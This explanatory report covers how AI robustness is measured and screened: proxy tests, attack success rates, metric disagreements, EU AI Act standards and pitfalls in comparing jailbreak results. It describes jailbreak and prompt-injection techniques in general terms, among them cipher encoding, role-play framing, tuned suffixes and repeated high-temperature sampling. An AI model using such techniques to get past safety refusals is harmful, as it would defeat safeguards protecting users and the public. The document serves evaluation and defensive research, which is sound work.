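# Cheap robustness proxies in model development and the later tests that confirm them

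## Robustness tests, their cost, and testing in two stages

A machine learning model that does well on ordinary inputs can still fail when the inputs change. An image classifier that reads road signs correctly in summer may misread them under snow, and a chat model that refuses to help with fraud may agree once a user rewords the request. A robustness test measures how often this happens. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some run them much earlier to decide which of many versions to keep. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so a developer may give every version a cheap test and run the thorough one only on the few that score best. The cheap test is then a *proxy*, and the thorough test whose result it should predict is the *reference test*.

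### The basic terms

*Robustness* is how well a model keeps a stated behaviour under a stated kind of change to its inputs or conditions. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) find the general idea of stable performance too vague to assess. The tester has to specify the changes, such as snow on a road sign, and a tolerance, which is how much loss of performance is acceptable. A model that supports clinical decisions gets a much smaller tolerance than a spam filter.

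An *attack* is a change that somebody chooses in order to make the model fail, unlike an accidental change such as snow on a road sign. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of black and white stickers on a road sign that cause a classifier to misread it. For chat models, the usual attack is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that bypasses the model's refusals, for instance by putting a harmful request inside a role play.

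A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For a classifier, the attacker might want any wrong label, know everything about the model, and be allowed to change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. For a chat model, the attacker might want usable instructions for a fraud, see only the chat window, and be allowed to send ten messages. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog will always "fool" the classifier.

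Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker can read the model's internal parameters and use them to calculate which pixels to change. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of a chat service does. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not true.

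Two numbers recur in the results. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. A classifier that labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but only 60 after an attacker alters them, has a robust accuracy of 60%. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. A chat model that complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests has an ASR of 30%, and a lower ASR is better for the developer. Neither number means much alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or attack objectives, and researchers disagree about which number to report.

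An attack on a classifier can be scored by comparing the classifier's label with the right answer. For a chat model, a *judge* has to read the reply and decide whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. If a reply opens with "Sure" but contains nothing of use, a rule that looks for refusal phrases would count the attack as a success, while a careful human reader might not. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) counted a success only when two separate classifier models both flagged the reply as harmful.

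### Why strong tests are expensive

A tester can easily estimate a classifier's average error rate on ordinary photographs by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand of them and counting the errors. Robustness to attack depends on the worst input an attacker can reach, which random sampling is unlikely to find. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but a determined attacker might find the failure directly.

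One common definition of robustness, which the same authors give, shows where the expense lies. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, $D$ a measure of distance between inputs, and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The quantity to measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right].$$

Measuring robustness means finding, for each input, the altered version $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ that does the most damage, then averaging that damage over all inputs. Averaging is easy, but finding the maximum requires a separate search for every input. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that solving this maximization exactly is computationally intractable in most practical settings. Testers therefore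 use attack algorithms that may not reach the worst case. Any failure these algorithms find is real, but finding none shows only that this particular search, run for this long, didn't find one. Mathematical proofs could establish that no such failure exists, but most proof methods have not scaled to large problems.

An attacker with white-box access to an image model can compute which way to adjust each pixel, because pixel values vary smoothly. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so an attack on a language model has to try out substitutions, and the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length. Schwinn and colleagues give this as the reason automated attacks on language models were still weak in early 2025, often falling well short of full success even against models with no defence.

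The search must also fit the model. Researchers tuned the existing attacks on existing defences, and an attack can fail against a new model for reasons that have little to do with robustness, for example because the defence distorts the signal that the search follows. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard stock attacks at default settings as insufficient. The tester has to work out why the defence stops them and build an *adaptive attack* that gets round it, then repeat much of this work for the next defence. NIST describes a history of researchers skipping adaptive attacks and publishing defences that looked good against weak attackers but broke under stronger ones.

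Much robustness testing has also needed people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed its own experts as they looked for a *universal jailbreak*, one attack that works across many harmful requests, on two leading systems released six months apart. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they took 10 minutes to break the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, and over 7 hours to break the later one using a new attack. So testing takes longest for well-defended models, the ones about which a developer most wants a reliable answer. Automation is taking over some of the labour, though the automated search still costs money. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, and one of its creators rates it above human testers at finding which version of an attack works.

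### Choices long before release

A developer has to choose among models at several points, most of them months before release, so these costs are harder to bear than they might be for a single test of one finished model. The developer chooses an architecture (the design of the network), training settings such as the number of safety training steps, and one of the *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. Later it chooses among fine-tuned variants, which have received extra training for chat or for using software tools. Three designs, four settings and ten checkpoints for each combination make 120 candidates.

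A model's robustness can vary a good deal between checkpoints. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three kinds of attack on Tulu 3, an openly available language model whose makers published a checkpoint after each stage of its later training. Each attack used ten queries per harmful request. Ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first of these stages, in which the model learns from example answers, and on 90% after the last. Success rates for the other two attacks rose from 42% to 79% and from 31% to 54%. Developers deploy the last checkpoint by default, and a team that tested only that one would not have learned that an earlier one was more robust. The team might still prefer the last checkpoint for other reasons. These results come from one family of models and one automatic judge, so the direction of the change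 may well differ elsewhere.

Companies say they test models before development ends. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that they are investing in evaluations for use throughout development, and that OpenAI's safety framework pairs scalable automated evaluations with deeper assessments by experts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Running cheap and deep tests side by side becomes *screening* only when developers use the cheap test's score to choose which models get the deep test.

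### An invented case

Suppose a team is training a chat model to refuse help with fraud and has twenty saved checkpoints and 300 harmful requests. In the first stage, the team sends every request, undisguised, to every checkpoint, and a judge marks the replies. A checkpoint's proxy score is the share of requests it answers. The reference test is a suite of attack programs. For each request, the programs try to make the model answer until one succeeds or all have run out of attempts.

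The team can estimate running times from measurements by Beyer and colleagues on one data-centre processor, where each request took about one second with plain prompting and 1,731 seconds with a suite of six attacks. At those rates, the first stage takes 100 minutes for all twenty checkpoints. The suite takes about 144 hours per checkpoint, or 120 days of processor time for all twenty, so the team keeps only three, which take 18 days.

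Suppose the three lowest proxy scores are 1.0%, 1.3% and 2.0%, and the suite then measures attack success rates of 34%, 22% and 41% for the same checkpoints. The team picks the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate, 22%. The proxy had ranked it second, but this did no harm because the proxy only had to get a good checkpoint into the final three.

Dropping a good checkpoint is a much worse mistake, however, than keeping a weak one. If a weak checkpoint gets into the final three, the team finds out when it runs the suite and has wasted six days of processor time. If the proxy ranks the best checkpoint ninth, nobody tests it again, and the team's results don't show the loss. Keeping six checkpoints would make that loss less likely but double the processor time for the second stage. After that stage, the team can also repeat the suite with more requests or longer searches, or use a test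 that does not share the proxy's likely errors.

The team could run a shortened version of the suite on all twenty models, but that would be another proxy, and it can overstate the robustness of some models more than others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a search-engine model before and after it was trained to resist attacks. The training seemed to reduce the attack success rate far more when the attack had a small search budget than when it had a larger one.

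### Three uses of a cheap score

A team can use proxy scores to rank candidates, predict the result of the reference test, or support a claim that a model is safe to release. Each use requires more evidence than the one before.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of the proxy. The team needs reason to believe that the proxy and the reference test put models like its own in much the same order, which means somebody has run both tests on a fair number of such models. The proxy's values can be far too low, as they were in the invented case, as long as the order stays roughly the same.

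Predicting suite scores is harder than ranking models, and a proxy that ranks well can still predict poorly. The team might set a ceiling of 30% on the suite and want to know which checkpoints fall below it without running the suite. It would then need a relation between the two scores that is steady enough to calculate one from the other, with a margin of error, and that holds for new models as well as those used to establish it. Beyer and colleagues found that plain harmful requests ranked models from different families very well, but the success rates were generally below 5% except for models with hardly any robustness. With the scores so close to zero, a straight line fitted to them predicted the suite's results badly. In the invented case, proxy scores of 1% and 2% differ by three requests out of 300, which is weak evidence for distinguishing a suite score of 34% from one of 41%.

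A claim that a model is safe to release concerns the people who will attack it after release, and they may use attacks that are not in the team's test suite. Even a perfect prediction of the suite's result would not show that the model can withstand those attacks. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, meaning that the developer has to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds. Fixed tests are especially weak evidence of this. Under the standard in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a study that tries one fixed disturbance against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

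In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported that it had run 1,500 attacks, assembled from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak in two of them, but its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), likewise warns that meeting the group's minimal standard does not make a model secure. AISI's experts, who invent new attacks when the known ones fail, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by the time of their report.

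A release decision therefore needs adaptive attacks on the specific model being considered, along with evidence about the safeguards around it. OpenAI now prepares *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proxy score could be a small part of a safety case, but a bad score can rule out a release on its own. For example, a model that gives fraud instructions to anyone who asks plainly isn't ready for release, and the team can learn this without using 144 hours of processor time.

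## Why robustness has no single agreed metric

To check a robustness proxy against a reference test, researchers must first decide what the test should measure. They have proposed dozens of metrics without agreeing on one, and different metrics can rank the same models differently.

### What a claim of robustness leaves open

Ben Braiek and Khomh take their definition of robustness from Freiesleben and Grote, who analysed the term in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2023. On that analysis, robustness is a relation between two things. One is the *target*, which should stay stable, and the other is the *modifier*, which changes. A full claim also needs the range of changes, called the *domain*, and the tolerance. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

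$$d\big(T,\;T_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m\in\mathcal{D}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the target has moved, $do(M=m)$ means setting the modifier to $m$, $\alpha$ is the tolerance, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the domain.

For a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the target could be its accuracy, the modifier the X-ray machine, the domain the five machines that a hospital owns, and the tolerance three percentage points. The same model might pass this test and fail when the patients are older than those in its training data. A company that only calls its chat model robust has specified none of these four things. A complete claim would be that the share of fraud requests the model answers rises by no more than two percentage points (target and tolerance) when users reword the request in any way that fits into ten messages (modifier and domain).

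Freiesleben and Grote argue that the different things called "robustness" are related, and they attribute much of the variety to differences in purpose. Resistance to attack is vital for a self-driving car but hardly matters to an epidemiologist who models the spread of a virus. They also see little sense in requiring robustness under all conditions, because every model does badly under some. Researchers could therefore accept the same definition of robustness and still report different numbers.

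The definition is also stricter than many metrics in use because it covers every change in the domain equally. If a model fails on one X-ray machine out of five, that is enough to disprove the claim that it is robust, however rarely the hospital uses that machine. An average over the five machines could hide the failure.

### The main kinds of metric

Some metrics concern changes that nobody intends, such as snow or a new camera. The simplest is the *robustness score*, which divides a classifier's accuracy on changed inputs by its accuracy on clean ones:

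$$R=\frac{A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This ratio can flatter a poor model. A classifier that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, and one that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.90, although the first still labels far more images correctly. *Effective robustness* compares a model $f$ with what other models would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

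where $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are accuracy on the original and the changed data, and $\beta$ is a curve, fitted to many other models, that predicts the second from the first.

Even a shared name doesn't guarantee a shared formula. *Mean corruption error* summarises a classifier's errors on damaged images, for instance blurred or snowy ones, at several levels of severity. Ben Braiek and Khomh's version divides the errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier that serves as a common reference point. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, which sets out 23 metrics for image classifiers, drop AlexNet and simply average the error rate $E_{s,c}$ over the $t$ severity levels of each corruption $c$:

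$$\text{mCE}_c=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}E_{s,c}.$$

A value of 0.6 means 60% of images wrong in this version, and roughly 60% of AlexNet's errors in the other.

For deliberate attacks, the usual metric is the attack success rate. Over $N$ attempts, with $S_k=1$ for a success and $S_k=0$ for a failure, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}S_k.$$

In a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 20 earlier studies out of 28 that evaluate attacks by this number alone. It still leaves a good deal open. A tester who runs several attacks can average their success rates, report the highest, or count the requests on which at least one attack worked. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, and never on the same one. The average and the highest rate are both 30%, but an attacker who tries both gets answers to 60 requests. (Attack success rates can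 differ for other reasons too, such as the judge and the number of attempts.)

Other metrics measure how large a change it takes to make the model fail. Guo and colleagues' *empirical boundary distance* starts from an image and moves away from it in many random directions until the classifier's label changes. If $d_i$ is the shortest such distance for image $i$, the metric is the average over $n$ images:

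$$\text{EBD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i.$$

Words have no equally natural distance, and so for chat models it is often more useful to measure the attacker's effort. This can be expert time, as in AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours, or computation. Xu and colleagues add up the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) over all $N$ rounds of an attack, including those that any helper model uses:

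$$T_{\text{token}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(T^{(i)}_{\text{prompt}}+T^{(i)}_{\text{output}}\Big).$$

In one study, the most successful attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, succeeded 97% of the time and used about 444,000 tokens on average. Another succeeded 57.5% of the time with fewer than 900 tokens. The higher success rate is the better guide to what a determined attacker can do, but the second attack may well cause more trouble in practice because almost anyone can afford to run it.

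All of these numbers record what happened in a test. A *guarantee* is a proof that no change within the domain can alter the answer. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs $x$, with correct label $y$, for which the tester can prove that

$$f(x')=y\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x')<\epsilon.$$

A model's true robust accuracy on a given set of inputs lies between its certified accuracy and its measured accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can be too low because proof methods fail on some inputs that are safe, and accuracy under attack can be too high because attacks miss some failures.

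For language models, theory has further to go. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, calls formal metrics for them underdeveloped and proposes one for models that return a verdict, such as judges. Let $R_{\text{class}}(h)$ be the expected probability that a model $h$ keeps its decision when its input changes slightly. For attacks that stay close to the original input, the model's vulnerability $V(h)$ then satisfies

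$$V(h)\le 1-R_{\text{class}}(h).$$

With enough tests, the attack success rate for a fixed family of attacks approaches $V(h)$. If 10% of those attacks succeed against a judge, its $R_{\text{class}}$ is therefore at most 0.9 and possibly much less, so a low success rate doesn't establish a high $R_{\text{class}}$. The bound also doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the entire input, as many jailbreaks do. For those, Maloyan uses a model fitted to data instead.

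Finally, the tester can attack the model alone or the product that contains it, with its input filters and safety instructions. If $\alpha$ is the success rate without a safeguard and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it, Xu and colleagues define the *defence success rate* as

$$\nu=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}.$$

A safeguard can score perfectly on jailbreak tests by making the model give everyone the same harmless non-answer, which also makes the model useless. Xu and colleagues therefore also report how much a safeguard changes the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

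### How far the metrics agree

On small, simple images the metrics agree fairly well. Guo and colleagues tested one undefended classifier and four defended ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. They measured robust accuracy under a strong set of attacks, boundary distance, and a second distance metric that counts the steps an attack needs. The undefended classifier came last on all three metrics, and the same defended classifier came first on all three. The order of the other three classifiers changed from metric to metric, but they were close together.

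On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the metrics no longer agreed. A defence called ALP had the largest boundary distance, 45.2, but 0.0% accuracy under the strong attacks. The undefended classifier had the second-largest distance, ahead of three defended ones, but took the fewest attack steps to fool. A likely reason is that boundary distance depends on random directions, while an attacker picks the direction in which the classifier is weakest. A large distance may therefore be evidence of robustness to random noise but only weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Robust accuracy didn't help much to rank these classifiers either, since none of those tested kept more than 1.5%.

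Chat models can rank differently depending on whether robustness is measured by the average or the worst case. Xu and colleagues ran 13 jailbreak attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest average attack success rate, 16.8%, against 23.6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the most successful attack on o1-mini reached 68.5%, while the most successful one on Gemini reached 64.0%, the lowest maximum of the ten models. The published rates move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 requests per attack, and with that many requests a gap of 4.5 points could easily be chance. A developer who cares about the worst case should probably treat the two models as equally robust.

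Adding a safeguard can reverse which of two models is more robust. One of the 13 attacks, CipherChat, puts the harmful request into a cipher. It succeeded on 68% of requests to Mistral-7B, another small open model, and on 20.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B. LlamaGuard, a model that screens inputs before the chat model sees them, cut the success rate by 90% for Mistral, to about 7%, but by only 22% for Llama, to about 16%. A team that chose Llama based on tests without the filter and then added it would have the less robust product, at least against this attack.

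### The same model under different operating conditions

Developers usually test a chat model in its default state, but most products add a *system prompt*, which gives the model standing instructions such as "act as a maths teacher". In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested whether such harmless instructions affect resistance to jailbreaks. They used three attacks to prepare prompts against each of seven small open models in its default state. They then sent the same prompts to each model under five system prompts, each of which gave it a personality trait, such as conscientiousness or extraversion.

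In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack's success rate. The largest jump was on Llama-2-7B, where one attack went from 2% in the default state to 58% under the conscientious personality. Some personalities lowered the success rate, and a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. No trait was safe or unsafe in general. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality added 4 points to the success rate of a second attack and none to that of the third.

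These shifts can reverse the ranking of two models. Under the attack that produced the 56-point jump, Llama-2-7B looked safer than Llama-2-13B in the default state, with a rate of 2% compared with 14%. With the conscientious personality, the smaller model rose to 58% while the larger one stayed at 14%.

Because personality prompts are made for experiments, Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts that users had shared online, again with one attack on Llama-2-13B. The attack succeeded 14% of the time by default. A philosophy tutor prompt raised that rate by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10. When they reworded each personality prompt ten times, the traits kept the same order on average, but the success rates changed. The rate for the agreeable personality was 6% with the original wording and averaged 18.4% with the new ones, moving from below the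 default rate to above it.

Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-13B's internal activity just before it began to reply, and the classifier predicted very accurately whether an attack would succeed. Across the six states, its average score rose and fell almost in step with the attack success rate. Ordinary instructions may therefore push a model towards or away from refusing, though the experiment doesn't show that this shift causes the failures.

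When Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, every model refused every request in every state. A team that used these plain requests as its screening proxy would have seen 42 identical scores of 0%.

In the notation of this study, a success rate is $\text{ASR}(m,a,s)$: it depends on the model $m$, the attack $a$ and the state $s$. To summarise how much the state matters, Park and colleagues propose an indicator based on the standard deviation of the success rate across states, with rates written as fractions:

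$$\text{SSI}(m,a)=1-2\cdot\text{Std}_{s}\big(\text{ASR}(m,a,s)\big).$$

A value of 1 means that the state makes no difference. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar results in the default state, at 88% and 90%, but their indicators are 0.881 and 0.621. The indicator is not useful by itself, because the highest value in the comparison, 0.977, belongs to Vicuna-7B, which the attack broke at least 94% of the time in every state.

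The models in this study are small and old by 2026 standards, and each rate in the main comparison rests on 50 requests and one automatic judge. Chance could explain a 10-point shift in a sample that size, but not a 56-point shift. Newer models may be steadier, but running the reference test with the system prompt that the product will use is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

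The European Union's AI Act doesn't settle the matter by prescribing a robustness metric. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article doesn't specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it. Under its second paragraph, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The third paragraph requires providers to declare a system's accuracy levels and metrics, but not its robustness metrics. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

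The Act also divides the subject differently from researchers. It classes resistance to errors and faults as robustness, and resistance to attackers, including those who craft inputs to fool a model, as cybersecurity. Most of the attack metrics above would therefore count as evidence about cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a legal analysis intended partly to bridge this gap between legal and machine learning terms, and to inform future benchmarks and standards.

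The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which are late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items in its request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a quality management standard for the Act as published, but lists the series that includes robustness, the "trustworthiness framework", as still under development. According to iTeh's *prEN 18282* entry, the draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026 and is due to be published in January 2027.

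The robustness standard may not specify a metric even when it is published. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards register, describes the planned content as high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to a particular field or application. That would fit Freiesleben and Grote's analysis, since the domain and the tolerance depend on the use, but it would leave the choice of metric largely to the developer. Narrower standards cover single kinds of evidence. For example, Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* entry describes a method for proving robustness properties of neural networks, which belongs with the guarantees above.

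### Choosing a model when the metrics disagree

Suppose a company is choosing between two chat models. Model A fails 5% of jailbreak tests and 30% of *prompt-injection* tests, which hide instructions in text the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Model B fails 15% of each. Neither model is better on both types of test, so the choice depends on the rule the company uses to compare them.

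| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17.5% | 15% | B |
| Worst threat | 30% | 15% | B |
| Weighted score, three quarters on jailbreaks | 11.25% | 15% | A |
| At most 20% on each threat | fails on injection | passes | B |
| At most 10% on each threat | fails on injection | fails on both | neither |
| Jailbreaks only (the product reads no outside text) | 5% | 15% | A |

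A *weighted score* multiplies each failure rate by the importance of the threat. If jailbreaks get a weight $w$ and injections get $1-w$, model A scores $5w+30(1-w)=30-25w$ and model B scores 15 whatever the weight. Model A has the lower, better score when $w$ is above 0.6. The company can base the weight on expected damage. Suppose it expects 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 100 injection attempts a month, and a successful injection does ten times as much damage as a successful jailbreak. The expected monthly damage, measured in successful jailbreaks, is then $50+300=350$ for model A and $150+150=300$ for model B. If an injection does only five times as much damage, the totals are 200 and 225, and model A is better. Few companies know the damage from an attack to within a factor of two, so the score can look far more exact than it is.

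The weighted score also assumes that the number of attempts of each type stays fixed. If attackers discover that model A is weak against injections, they will send more of them, which is the main argument for judging a model by its worst threat. However, judging by the worst threat means comparing 30% on an injection suite with 5% on a jailbreak suite, and the injection suite may simply be harder.

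A *minimum standard for each threat* avoids that comparison because each result only has to meet its own limit. It also prevents a good jailbreak result from making up for a dangerous injection result. Both models can fail this standard, whereas ranking them by average or worst-case result never rejects both. But the company has to justify its limits. With a limit of 20%, a model at 19% passes and one at 21% fails, even though the tests may be unable to distinguish them.

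A *full profile* reports every result with its threat model and operating conditions. A customer whose product reads no outside text can therefore reach a different decision from the same data than one whose product does. But a profile identifies a best model only if one candidate beats the others on every metric. With 23 metrics that will rarely happen, and a team that favours one model can usually find a few metrics on which that model scores best.

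The best argument for one headline number is that if the team fixes the formula before it sees any results, nobody can pick a metric afterwards to suit a favourite. One number also lets outsiders compare models from different companies, and a team with 120 candidates needs some way to rank them. But a reader who sees only 17.5% and 15% learns nothing about model A's weakness with outside text, which is the difference that matters here, and would probably think the models much alike. A single number also gives developers a target to train towards, and they may improve it by working on the threats that are easiest to fix.

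The rules work better together than alone. The company can first drop the threats its product doesn't face, then reject any model that misses the minimum for a remaining threat, and use a weighted score only to rank the models that pass. It should also try a few other plausible weights. If the winner changes, as it does here between five and ten times the damage, the score isn't enough to choose a model, and the company would do better to refine its damage estimate or fix model A's weakness. It should publish the profile in either case.

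The same choice comes up earlier, during screening. A team that screens only with a quick jailbreak test will keep model A and may drop model B before running an injection test. If the product reads email, dropping B means losing the better model, and a more accurate jailbreak proxy would not have prevented that mistake.

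## When two attack success rates can be compared

A company that compares candidate models by attack success rate has to check that the rates measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rates in published comparisons often don't, and that researchers therefore draw unsupported conclusions about safety.

They use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers future patients, so the two percentages matter only as estimates of survival in that wider population. The true quantity being estimated is called the *estimand*. If the researchers counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one, the estimands would differ,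 and a larger trial wouldn't make the percentages comparable.

On this argument, a comparison of attack success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, are worth comparing for the claim at hand. *Measurement validity* means that each measured rate estimates its estimand well.

### What a success rate estimates

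To state the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues extend the threat model with a probability distribution. Their *probabilistic threat model* has three parts:

$$\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C}).$$

The success criterion $s$ takes a request and a reply, and equals 1 if the reply really is behaviour the developer wants to prevent and 0 otherwise. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they have. The tester must also decide how to combine several tries at one request into a single result, a step called *aggregation*.

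Nobody can observe $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$ directly, so a real test uses a judge in place of $s$ and a list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$. Either can be a poor substitute. One well-known study used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies, one of which asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such requests looks less robust than one that refuses them, even though its answers may not break the policy.

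The conditions matter just as much, as Park and colleagues showed with system prompts. GCG is an attack that adds a tuned string of characters to each request. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that leaving out Llama-3.1-8B's standard system message cut GCG's success rate from 77% to 47%. Two laboratories could publish these numbers for the same model and attack, and a reader might mistake the difference for progress.

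### Success over repeated tries

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.01$, this is 1% for one try, 63% for 100 tries and 98% for 392.

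The researchers who proposed Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89 for it on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's randomness. They drew eight replies with each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge flagged that one. GCG spent 500 steps tuning a string of characters but got only one reply per request. The two rates therefore estimate different things and don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the strings it produced along the way.

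They then tested repetition without any attack. They sent the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B Chat, unchanged, 50 times each, at a *temperature* (the main randomness setting) of 2.0, which is very high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with a similar number of tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. The 83% is also a poor guide to real harm, because some of the requests were harmless and the judge had 50 chances per request to make a mistake. But it does show that a new attack given 50 tries per request needs to beat sending the same request unchanged 50 times.

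Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found much the same at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were counted a success on 50% of the requests. One researcher read the replies and put the figure at about 42%, in an informal count without fixed criteria.

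The number of replies allowed per request can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that wraps the request in nested fiction and one that repeatedly rewords it. They first allowed the fiction attack one reply per request and the rewording attack up to 25. The fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests and the rewording attack on 64%. When both were limited to five replies, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

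### A reversal between two models

Repeated attempts can reverse the ranking of models as well as attacks. Suppose that on each attempt, model A complies with any harmful request with probability 0.02. Model B complies with probability 0.5 on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. The table shows the expected share of requests with at least one successful attempt.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
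|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

A team that screens with one try per request will keep model A and may drop model B. But from the sixth try on, model A is the less robust of the two, and after 100 tries per request an attacker has gotten harmful answers from it to almost nine requests in ten. The one-try score correctly shows that a user who asks only once is less likely to get a harmful answer from model A, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

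The general formula shows why. If $p_P$ is the chance of success on request $P$, the expected success rate with $K$ tries is

$$\text{ASR}_K=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[1-(1-p_P)^K\big].$$

For $K=1$, the attack success rate is the average probability, across requests, that the model complies. As $K$ grows, the rate approaches the share of requests with which the model has any chance of complying, whether that chance is one in two or one in a thousand. Among models with the same success rate at $K=1$, those with a small chance of complying with each of many requests therefore do worst when attempts are repeated.

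Chouldechova and colleagues observed this spreading in a single model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 under most randomness settings, but the rate over 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, the model became less likely to answer some requests that it had often answered at lower temperatures, and slightly more likely to answer many that it had almost always refused. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-try average, but they left more requests with some chance of success.

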